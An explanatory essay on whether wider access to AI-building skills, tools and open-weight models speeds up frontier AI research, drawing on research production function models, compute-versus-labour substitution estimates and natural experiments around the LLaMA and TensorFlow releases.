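# Does Wider Access to AI-Building Skills Speed Up AI Research?

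## What wider access means and how it could change the pace of research

Wider access to AI-building skills means that more people can train, modify or run AI models. In the early 2010s, this work required advanced mathematics, expensive computers and software that each laboratory largely wrote for itself. Free courses, free software, downloadable models and AI programs that write code have since lowered those barriers. The newcomers' effect on the pace of AI research is much less clear. They might make discoveries that the leading companies would have missed, or they might mostly apply existing ones.

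The question covers two kinds of research. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same at lower cost. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. If wider access speeds up only capability research, safeguards fall further behind the systems they are meant for. The frontier consists of the strongest systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build.

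### How people build a model

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts until the model does its task well. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small example, a teaching project called nanochat. It contains everything needed to make a simple chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). *Train a Chat Model with NanoChat*, a guide from the chip company NVIDIA, lists the steps in order.

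The builder starts with data, which for a chatbot is text, and trains a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into short pieces and numbers them. The next step, pretraining, is long and costly. The model guesses the next piece of text, and the software measures the error and shifts each of the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over billions of pieces of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of example conversations, so that the model answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Finally, the builder tests the model on questions with known answers. The basic nanochat model gets about 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would earn 25%.

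Almost everyone leaves the arithmetic of this process to a framework, free software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that works out how each weight should change and sends the calculations to the chips. The chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run a model. For nanochat, Karpathy suggested renting a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $24 an hour. Four hours of training, which costs roughly $100, produces a model that can hold a conversation.

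### How the barriers fell

Jeremy Howard had just spent two years running a medical AI company when he described the obstacles in *Launching fast.ai* (October 2016). Training a model was slow manual work, and even top practitioners did not know until the end whether it would succeed. No mature tools existed to check the set-up, and the skill belonged to "a small and exclusive group of mathematicians."

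Knowledge was the first barrier to fall. In 2011 Stanford University offered three free online courses, each of which drew about 100,000 sign-ups or more, according to *Origins of the Modern MOOC (xMOOC)*. One was Andrew Ng's course on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Class Central, a site that tracks online courses, put the course's total at 4.8 million learners by the time the education company Coursera retired it. Howard and the mathematician Rachel Thomas put their fast.ai course online on 24 December 2016, and Howard (2022), in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*, counted hundreds of thousands of students. These counts of sign-ups and students are large, but they don't show how many people went on to train a model of their own, let alone do research.

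Software tools then became more widely available. Google's researchers had used an in-house system called DistBelief since 2011, but Dean and Monga (2015) wrote in *TensorFlow* that it was hard to configure and so tied to Google's internal infrastructure that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. On 9 November 2015 Google released its replacement, TensorFlow, for anyone to use. Meta's PyTorch came out in 2016 (*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, 2024). A researcher at one university could now run a method from another without rebuilding the underlying software.

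Open weights, which anyone may download, run and change, removed much of the need to train models from scratch. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that they give researchers outside industry large, already tested models to work with, using less compute and engineering. In the best-known case, Meta shared its language model LLaMA with selected researchers in early 2023, and someone leaked the weights. Within about a month, hobbyists were producing improved versions. Fortune (2023) reported on an internal memo in which a Google engineer, Sernau, wrote that "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop" were now enough for experiments that had once taken a whole research laboratory.

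The most recent change is coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human direction. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, in February 2025. Earlier aids made it easier to learn to program a model, whereas an agent can do part of the programming itself. Courses now cover these agents too. Andrew Ng's website, for example, advertises one on developing software with them.

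Access to compute and money is harder to assess. The price of a given amount of computation on graphics chips, which are used to train AI models, has fallen by more than 99% since 2006, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. But frontier companies responded by buying far more computation. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 operations, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the four-hour nanochat run used 10^20 at most, about a millionth as many as the largest runs.

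A model that is free to download can still be too expensive or difficult to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's release from access to it, which also depends on hardware, technical skill and adequate documentation. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines required at least $200,000 worth of chips, or $300,000 at full numerical precision. Smaller models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Outsiders can therefore do quite a lot with open weights, but mostly with models much smaller than the largest ones.

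The number of people building AI has still grown. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, and some 101,000 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the number of AI projects rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025. Only 206,880 of those, fewer than 4%, had ten or more "stars", the site's mark of approval. Most of the rest are personal or experimental projects that few people look at.

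### From more builders to a faster frontier

Entrants are people who can build AI only because a barrier fell. They can advance the frontier of AI research only if they run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and some of those experiments produce a new method. A frontier laboratory then has to hear about the method, and it has to work in a model far larger than the one it came from.

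Many entrants never run an experiment in this sense, and many don't want to. Someone who trains a standard image classifier to spot tuberculosis on X-rays may do a great deal of good without discovering anything new about how to build models. Howard had this use in mind for fast.ai. He wanted doctors, farmers and teachers to solve their own problems with existing methods. This spread of known methods to more people is called diffusion, and a course can succeed completely at it without leading to any new discoveries.

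Academics and hobbyists publish their papers and code, so news of a real discovery usually spreads well, though it can take time. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, circulated among a few enthusiasts of the text game AI Dungeon well before most of the field knew of it. Once it was public, laboratories began training their models to reason that way. Companies share less with outsiders. Stanford HAI found that 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 were released without their training code, so outsiders probably spend some effort rediscovering what a company already knows.

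It is harder to show that a trick that helps a small model also helps a large one. The trick may correct a weakness that large models don't have, or its benefit may shrink as the model grows. Checking this takes big training runs, which entrants cannot pay for.

Each step depends on the one before, so losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million entrants run one original experiment each and one in ten thousand finds a genuine improvement. That gives 100 improvements. If the laboratories notice half of them and a fifth of those survive at scale, ten reach the frontier. Ten overstates the gain if the laboratories would soon have found eight of them anyway, because those eight would only arrive a little sooner. The total gain could be large or close to nothing, depending on rates that nobody has measured well.

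Wider access can also speed up research by giving laboratories more people to hire, even if outsiders make no discoveries themselves. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* lists recruitment among the reported reasons for Google's release of TensorFlow, along with wider adoption and ideas from the crowd. A graduate who learned on free tools and then joins a frontier laboratory adds to research there, but only to the extent that the laboratory was short of people.

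### Three hypotheses about the effect

One argument for wider access is that more experimenters mean faster discovery. When Google gave TensorFlow away, it said in its *TensorFlow* announcement that it hoped academics, engineers and hobbyists would exchange ideas through working code as well as papers, which would "accelerate research on machine learning." In a memo published by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Sernau went further and claimed that this was already happening with LLaMA: "Many of the new ideas are from ordinary people." *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reports more activity among language-model researchers after LLaMA's release, but its data are too limited to support strong causal claims. Google and Sernau both had reasons to promote this view, since Google wanted people to adopt its software and Sernau wanted Google to change its strategy.

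**One view is that AI research is limited by compute, capital and intent rather than skill.** Its supporters argue that AI techniques tend to be simple once found, and that knowledge of them spreads through papers, leaks, conference gossip and staff who change employers. They conclude that many competent engineers could follow the frontier companies fairly closely if they had the chips, the money and the wish to do so. On this view, another million people who can train a small model would change little compared with a sharp fall in the price of compute.

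The counts of finished models fit this second view. Of the notable models that Stanford HAI listed for 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. Yet academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and it also leads among the hundred most cited. Model counts don't show where the ideas in the models came from. The disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. More people with laptops should mean more progress if laptop-sized tests reliably predict what will help a giant model, but if only large runs are informative, the extra people will mostly be waiting for chips.

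**Free tools mainly shorten the time from paper to product.** This argument came up in an online forum exchange about funding free software. Some participants were planning a market to reward people who produce public goods, and they worried that it might hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Someone replied that funding free machine-learning libraries would mostly cut the time between a researcher's paper and the method's use in a huge number of ordinary projects. This had happened with image recognition. Once the standard type of neural network for images became popular, training a classifier became routine and people got an easy-to-use tool, but stronger AI did not directly arrive any sooner.

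The same reply allowed for an indirect effect, in which wider use makes the gains from research visible to investors, who then put more money into it. How much this matters depends on whether practical use lags far behind what models can already do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to suggest a large lag, because it was impressive and yet nobody had a competent virtual assistant. Self-driving cars and medical AI suggested otherwise, because their delays seemed to come from practical problems that capability research had skipped over, so better libraries alone would not have made existing models much more useful there.

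Other participants doubted that charitable funding would change much in either direction, because companies already give away good machine-learning software and volunteers cannot keep up with PyTorch. Companies do this for selfish reasons, such as making a rival's private advantage worthless. Funders might do better to support neglected software, such as tools for testing and verification, some of which would help safety research. One participant pointed out that progress may seem to happen in public simply because private progress is out of sight, a problem that applies to nearly all the evidence on this subject.

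### Three outcomes that people confuse

People arguing about access often don't distinguish between a faster frontier, faster catching up and faster deployment. The frontier moves faster if the world's best system reaches a given level of ability sooner than it otherwise would have. Catching up is faster if other groups reach that level sooner after the first group does. Deployment is faster if businesses and the public start using an existing ability sooner.

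GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, illustrates the second of these. It cost roughly $43,000 to train. By March 2026, contributors to nanochat had a recipe for training a model that beat GPT-2 on a standard set of tests. Training took about two hours on eight rented chips and cost around $48. This roughly 900-fold fall in cost puts a former frontier model within a student's budget, but the frontier had also advanced in those seven years. Some of the savings may have come from methods that would also make a giant model cheaper to train, which could help the leaders too, but the price drop alone doesn't show this.

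The outcomes can also affect one another. Followers who catch up quickly may push the leaders to hurry, or may reduce the profits that fund the leaders' next training run. Deployment brings in revenue and investment, which was a premise of the forum argument. These effects take longer to appear than a jump in downloads or course enrolments, and they are harder to trace to any one release. Deployment alone could raise the count of new GitHub projects by millions with no change at the frontier.

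## What economic models of research predict

Economists estimate the effect of adding researchers with a standard formula called a research production function, which relates the pace of discovery to the people and equipment that go into research. Most AI forecasters now use a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. It gives an idea of how much faster research would go if many people who take a free course went on to do research, although it can't predict how many will do so. It also gives an idea of how much the speedup depends on the compute they can use.

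### Building the formula

The formula starts with A, the quality of AI methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method halves that compute, A doubles. The pace of discovery is how much A rises in a year.

Two inputs drive the pace: L, the number of researchers, and K, the compute available for their experiments. The most common way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas function:

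research effort = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute, and 1−α, the labour exponent, is the weight of researchers. Economists call such exponents elasticities. With a labour exponent of 0.8, 1% more researchers produce about 0.8% more research effort. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both researchers and compute doubles the effort.

Researchers who work at the same time often try the same ideas. Economists call the resulting loss the duplication penalty, or "stepping on toes", and they model it by raising research effort to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. Nobody's work overlaps if λ is 1, while at 0.5, doubling the pace of research takes four times the effort.

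The other correction is for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. A number β (beta) measures how quickly this happens. The whole formula is then:

pace of discovery = θ × (K^α × L^(1−α))^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant θ (theta) only sets the units. When β is above zero, the percentage growth of A slows unless research effort keeps rising. Computer chips are the usual example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

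### A worked example

Suppose that free courses and tools double the number of AI researchers overnight. If the newcomers are as able as the existing researchers, total compute stays the same, and the labour exponent is 0.8, the pace of discovery rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. It doesn't double because twice as many people share the same compute.

Duplication reduces the gain. With a λ of 0.5, the factor falls from 1.74 to its square root, about 1.32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for research in general, which assumes less duplication and would give a factor of about 1.52.

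Differences in ability matter even more. If each newcomer gets a tenth as much done as an established researcher, doubling the headcount adds only 10% to the effective workforce. The pace of research then rises by a factor of 1.1^0.8, or about 8%, before accounting for duplication. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute and researchers already use all that is available, newcomers add nothing to the pace, however able they are.

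These initial gains fade because a faster pace uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. The lasting effect is a head start, whose size depends on the return to research, λ/β. This ratio is the number of times A eventually doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 1 for AI, because methods and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.

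With a return of 1, the equally able newcomers eventually raise A to 74% above what it would otherwise have been. If A triples every year, that gain equals about six months of progress. Newcomers who are one tenth as productive add less than four weeks. A single wave of course graduates would not permanently raise the growth rate of A, because that would require the research workforce to keep growing faster than before.

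### Where the labour exponent comes from

The exponent of 0.8 comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), in which Douglas and Verstyuk tried to explain about five decades of AI progress with the Cobb-Douglas function. They measured compute by converting official US figures on investment in computers from dollars into computing power and subtracting depreciation. They measured labour by counting the Americans whose occupation in census data was "computer systems analysts and computer scientists." They then compared the prediction with six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, chess programs' ratings, the best scores on one language test, the best scores on one image test, and their own index, which combines results from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets.

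Douglas and Verstyuk inferred a labour exponent of 0.8 and a compute exponent of 0.2 from payrolls, and fitted only the constant that moves each curve up or down. They used a textbook argument about how firms spend money. A firm that wants as much research as possible for its budget will shift money between people and compute until an extra dollar would produce the same amount of research spent on either. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. In 2017, employees' pay made up about 80% of the value added by American companies that sell scientific research and development, compared with about 55% in the economy as a whole.

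The model fits the data well for such a simple one. R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, ranges from 0.66 for the image test to 0.93 for patents. The model is less accurate on growth rates. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the whole period, but the benchmark measures doubled about every three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is because AI has been taking a growing share of all computing power, whereas they had assumed a constant share. They point to Nvidia, whose revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

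The fit is better evidence for the compute exponent of 0.2 than for the labour exponent of 0.8. Compute doubled about every two years, so compute raised to the power 0.2 doubled about every ten years. That matches the growth of papers and patents without any contribution from the labour term. The 0.8 is based on the payroll figure and the assumption that the two exponents add up to one.

US computing employment is also a weak stand-in for the number of AI researchers. It includes people who maintain company databases and office systems, most of whom have never trained a model, and leaves out students, hobbyists and everyone abroad. Douglas and Verstyuk reply that the count can be far too large as long as it rises and falls in proportion to the true number. It seems doubtful that it does, because by their own account the growth of this workforce slowed substantially after 2000, while the Stanford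 figures show that the yearly number of AI publications grew two and a half times between 2013 and 2024.

The same spending argument gives a very different labour exponent for a frontier company. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that OpenAI spends between 59% and 75% of its research money on compute. Their central figure of about two thirds implies a labour exponent of only about one third. This is consistent with a separate estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model.

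The table repeats the worked example with both exponents. Each figure is the immediate rise in the pace of discovery when the number of researchers doubles and compute doesn't change.

| Newcomers | Labour exponent 0.8 | Labour exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally able, no duplication | 74% | 26% |
| Equally able, λ = 0.5 | 32% | 12% |
| One tenth as productive, no duplication | 8% | 3% |
| One tenth as productive, λ = 0.5 | 4% | 2% |

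The right-hand column is probably the better guide to frontier research, since it comes from a company that does such research. But an exponent estimated from a firm's payroll describes employees who use the firm's computers, and someone who learns to train models at home doesn't get access to OpenAI's chips.

### Whether people can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas function has a built-in assumption about how easily people can stand in for machines. A more general formula lets that vary:

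research effort = (α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The new number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a σ of 2 would use 2% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. At 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at 0 the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and lorries.

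Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ at frontier laboratories. They gathered 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job adverts, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They then checked how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

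In their baseline version, which uses raw compute, σ is 2.58. Compute became far cheaper over the period while wages rose, and the laboratories bought so much more compute that its share of their spending went up. Buyers behave this way when the cheaper input can partly replace the more expensive one.

In the other version, Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments. They divided a laboratory's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, which gives the number of full-sized trial runs it could run. Frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose, and rose faster than wages. The laboratories still didn't shift their spending from experiments to people. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that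 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both numbers are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Every laboratory in their data therefore has enough research compute for exactly a third of a frontier experiment each year. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which makes a close fit less impressive. They warn that the estimate from that equation in particular "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether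 it did.

The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's earlier findings as "inconclusive."

The two versions have opposite implications for entrants with little compute. If σ is well above 1, a clever design or a series of small tests can replace an expensive run, and someone with a rented machine can add to progress. If σ is near zero and the scarce input is the near-frontier experiment, the same person adds nothing, because companies already have more ideas than they can test at full size.

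Whitfill and Wu include a multiplier for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at one thousandth of the frontier scale predicts the full-sized result, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. The lessons of the four-hour nanochat run would have to hold across a gap about a thousand times wider than that.

The two estimates are far apart. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) considers a case between them, with mild complementarity (a ρ of −0.2, and so a σ of about 0.83). In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The next table applies the formula to smaller increases, giving people and compute equal weight and leaving out duplication.

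| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 1.47 times the pace | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.83 (mild complements) | 1.40 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | No change | No change | No change |

The first three rows are nearly the same for a doubling. Forecasters argue about σ because they want to know what would happen if millions of AI systems worked as researchers, and at that scale the answer depends almost entirely on σ. For a doubling of human researchers, σ matters mainly if it is close to zero. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the years without either becoming a hard limit, which is one argument against a near-zero σ for raw compute. The argument is weaker if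 near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, since larger models have absorbed much of the extra compute.

### What slower compute growth would do

Another way to compare the two inputs is to estimate how progress would change if one of them grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for compute. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown exponentially for years. In the paper's main model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

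That result follows largely from Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experimental compute can stand for all the effort that goes into better methods, which means the number of researchers has no effect in their model. They defend this assumption as plausible and simple, but in an appendix they add researchers as a second input. In that version, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45%, provided the number of researchers keeps growing as before.

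The appendix seems to contain a mistake, because it gives researchers the exponent of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. Swapping the two exponents brings the slowdown closer to half again. With the researchers' exponent at one third, an extra percentage point of growth in compute raises the time horizon's growth about five times as much as an extra percentage point of growth in researchers. With the exponents as printed, it raises it about twice as much. Compute has an advantage in either case because it is also needed to train the final model, however many researchers there are.

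### Evidence on duplication and harder ideas

Tamay Besiroglu's *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) was an early test of the formula on AI itself. Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each area of machine learning, and progress by results on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. According to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, the number of researchers rose but progress did not visibly speed up.

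Besiroglu's data fit two explanations for why progress stayed steady as the number of researchers grew. The additional researchers may have contributed nothing, or ideas may have become harder to find, in which case the formula implies that progress would have slowed without the extra people. Telling these explanations apart would require a field in which the number of researchers stopped growing while everything else stayed the same.

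Later studies have focused on the return to research, and their results differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. It adds a new estimate of 1.07 for AI in general, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In the worked example, equally able newcomers produced a head start of six months. That head start would be five months with a return of 0.83 and more than eleven months with a return of 1.89.

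The duplication penalty is even harder to estimate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that when research effort and its results both grow smoothly, researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β but can learn almost nothing about either one separately. Heavy duplication with ideas that stay fairly easy to find looks the same in the data as light duplication with ideas that quickly get harder to find. In the best-known data on US productivity, effort and results move together so closely that 67 yearly figures provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

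Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out from those data that λ is zero, which would mean the number of researchers has no effect. They think that anyone who believes the number matters must have reasons beyond those data. They also cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. The values of 0.5 and 0.75 in the worked example are therefore reasonable assumptions, but nobody has measured λ for AI entrants.

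λ could be higher or lower for newcomers than for other researchers. Thousands of people who take the same course and then download the same model may well try the same few improvements. But a radiologist or a linguist who learns to train models might try something that no computer scientist would have thought of. The formula uses a single λ for everyone, so it leaves out the variety of backgrounds that supporters of wider access count on.

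### Researchers of different ability

Another difficulty, which Erdil and colleagues mention, is that the next person to join a field may be less productive than the average person already in it. Whether this applies to entrants may depend on what once kept them out. Some barriers, such as the price of a degree or a powerful computer, had little to do with talent, but others, such as the mathematics, may have selected for people who were good at research.

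The worked example dealt with this by counting ten weak researchers as one strong one. Tadepalli objects to that kind of arithmetic because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible.

In Tadepalli's alternative model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, and some workers can do only some of them. Tadepalli built the model for AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to people with limited skills. Suppose entrants can write code and run standard tests, these make up half of all research tasks, and only established researchers can do the rest. With Tadepalli's main value for how well one task can replace another (0.61), even an unlimited number of entrants could raise total research effort at most about sixfold. If they can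 do only a fifth of the tasks, the limit is about 1.8-fold.

Average productivity can hide differences among entrants that affect how much they contribute to research. Entrants who are one tenth as productive on average might all be mediocre, or one in ten might be as good as anyone at OpenAI while the others contribute nothing. The simple formula gives an 8% gain in both cases. In the task model, the second group contributes more once there are many entrants, because its best members can do the hardest tasks and don't run into the ceiling. Wider access might therefore help research mostly by finding a few exceptional people.

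The amount that a newcomer has to learn may also be rising. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* examines the size of research teams and the number of works cited per paper between 1983 and 2023, and presents the trends as decent evidence that this burden of knowledge is increasing in AI. The evidence is indirect, since teams can grow for other reasons, such as the need to share expensive equipment. If the burden is growing, courses and tools have to improve just to keep newcomers from needing more time before they can do research.

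### The researchers whom the data leave out

All these estimates leave out some outside contributions to AI research, which is a particular problem when the question is about outsiders. Ho and Whitfill point out that figures on staff and compute at AI companies exclude everyone who works elsewhere, although OpenAI often draws on academic research. Counting papers includes academics but misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Residual connections, for example, are standard in today's language models, and the inspiration for them came largely from computer vision.

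Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities, which the estimates leave out, than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth in total research effort for the same progress, and so raise the estimated return to research. This higher estimate would apply to research effort in general and would not show how much of the progress came from outside the companies. They also note the counterargument that ideas from outside the companies may not work at frontier scale.

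Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report findings by Gundlach and co-workers that better pretraining methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year for small models. If this difference comes from the methods themselves, someone who can afford only small models will struggle even to notice many of the most valuable improvements. But the difference may instead have arisen because companies looked for methods that suit the large models they planned to build. In that case, there could be many good methods for small models that hardly anyone has tried to find, and entrants would be well placed to look for them.

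Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute and compares what they achieve. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people or twice the compute. Both methods would measure the value of extra staff inside a laboratory. To learn what people outside can do, researchers would need cases in which many outsiders suddenly gained a new tool or model.

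## What happened when tools and models were released to everyone

When Google gave away TensorFlow in November 2015, and when Meta shared LLaMA for free in February 2023, many people gained a tool at a known time, so economists could study what changed afterwards. They call this a natural experiment, in which something outside the investigator's control changes conditions for one group but not another. Unlike in a real experiment, people aren't assigned to the groups by chance, so the reliability of the comparison depends largely on how well the groups match.

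The AI studies mostly measure things close to research, such as programming activity and job adverts. The better evidence on research itself comes from other sciences where a tool suddenly became cheaper.

### How difference-in-differences works

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, the economist Mahyar Habibi studied the release of LLaMA with a method called difference-in-differences. Just comparing researchers' activity before and after the release would be misleading, because interest in language models was already surging in early 2023. Habibi therefore added a comparison group of programmers whom LLaMA should hardly have affected. Their activity gives an idea of how much the researchers' activity would have changed anyway. The calculation is a subtraction:

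effect = (change among language-model researchers) − (change among other programmers)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers go from 10 pieces of work a week to 18, while the other programmers go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6 extra pieces of work a week. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as the time of year. It also removes lasting differences between the groups, because it compares each group with its own past.

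Comparing the two groups can't remove the effect of another event that affects only the researchers at about the same time, such as the release of a rival model. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without LLaMA, an assumption known as parallel trends. This can't be tested directly, so the usual substitute is to check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before LLaMA's release.

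### LLaMA and researchers' activity

Habibi measured activity by counting GitHub contributions, which are mostly code changes but also include code reviews and proposed changes. The researchers studied were about 6,400 people who had worked on the code accompanying language-model papers, excluding Meta employees. The comparison group was about 4,800 people who had worked on any of 20 popular projects outside AI, such as a game engine and a text editor. The data cover 21 weeks around the release on 24 February 2023.

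In the first week, the researchers' activity fell significantly. Habibi says they were probably trying out the new model instead of working on their existing projects. Activity then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Excluding the first week, it rose by about 120% of its earlier average relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval roughly 80% to 160%).

The table gives the estimates for university and industry researchers, identified from their GitHub profiles. The last two rows use daily data ending just before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, in case that release caused some of the later rise.

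| Version of the estimate | All researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +120% | +135% | +89% |
| Allowing for earlier trends | +134% | +145% | +113% |
| Before GPT-4 | +34% | +31% | +40% |
| Before GPT-4, allowing for earlier trends | +62% | +59% | +75% |

The rise appears in every version, but its size varies a lot. The shorter period gives smaller figures, which Habibi expected because activity was still building up. A daily chart shows no jump when GPT-4 came out.

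Habibi got the 120% rise by averaging each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who had done little before. It doesn't mean that the researchers did more than twice as much work in total. For example, someone who goes from one contribution a week to three has a rise of 200%, and someone who goes from 20 to 22 has a rise of 10%. Their average rise is 105%, but their combined output has grown by only 19%. When Habibi used plain counts instead, the effect was about 0.8 extra contributions per person per week, which is still a statistically significant increase.

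The difference between academia and industry is also weaker than the main estimate suggests. Academics had the larger rise over the full period but the smaller one before GPT-4, and in plain counts both groups gained about 0.8 contributions a week. The contrast is clearer in changes to public code, where Habibi found a significant increase among academics and no significant increase among people in industry. That contrast could be due to chance, since the two estimates are close given their margins of error. Companies may also have been doing more work in private.

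Habibi is cautious about saying the release caused the increase. The researchers' activity was already rising moderately relative to the other programmers' before the release, although adjusting for that trend doesn't shrink the estimate. The field was also unusually busy at the time. There are no data on who used LLaMA, so some of the increase may come from people who didn't use it.

Another problem is that the choice of researchers may push the estimate up. Habibi downloaded the list of papers in January 2024, almost a year after LLaMA's release. The sample therefore seems to include people who started their first language-model project after the release, and who count as researchers partly because they were active then. The comparison group may have the same problem, though probably less so because its projects are older.

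Even a reliable estimate would only measure activity, because a GitHub contribution could be anything from a new training method to a corrected typo. Habibi uses the counts as a proxy for research effort and doesn't try to measure discoveries. The sample also leaves out hobbyists who downloaded the leaked weights but never worked on a paper, the people wider access was supposed to bring in.

Developers who built on LLaMA reported that their models came close to GPT-4 or slightly passed it, MathCoder on a test of mathematical reasoning and WizardCoder on a test of programming. The original LLaMA models had been far behind on both. This is a good result for people who couldn't have trained a large model themselves, but the two tests cover narrow areas. On MMLU, a broader exam, the best closed models stayed ahead of the best open ones throughout the period that Habibi examined.

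### TensorFlow, company values and jobs

The effects of TensorFlow's 2015 release have been studied over a longer period, though for companies and workers instead of researchers. In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) used the skills people list on LinkedIn to estimate each publicly traded company's AI expertise in every quarter from 2014 to 2017. If TensorFlow made AI staff easier to find, companies already set up to use them should have gained the most. Rock left out Google, which knew about the release in advance.

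After the release, each additional 1% of AI skills at a company was associated with about $11 million more in market value. Other versions of the calculation gave $7 million to $11 million. The gains began around the end of 2015, and companies with more AI skills had not been noticeably pulling ahead before then. Rock found no comparable response in similar tests on related skills.

The companies did not become measurably more productive over the same years. Rock found no significant link between a company's AI skills and its revenue after accounting for its assets and workforce. Share prices more likely rose because investors expected the wages of AI staff to fall, possibly years later. A company that had already paid for the data and systems to use AI could then expect to make more money from them.

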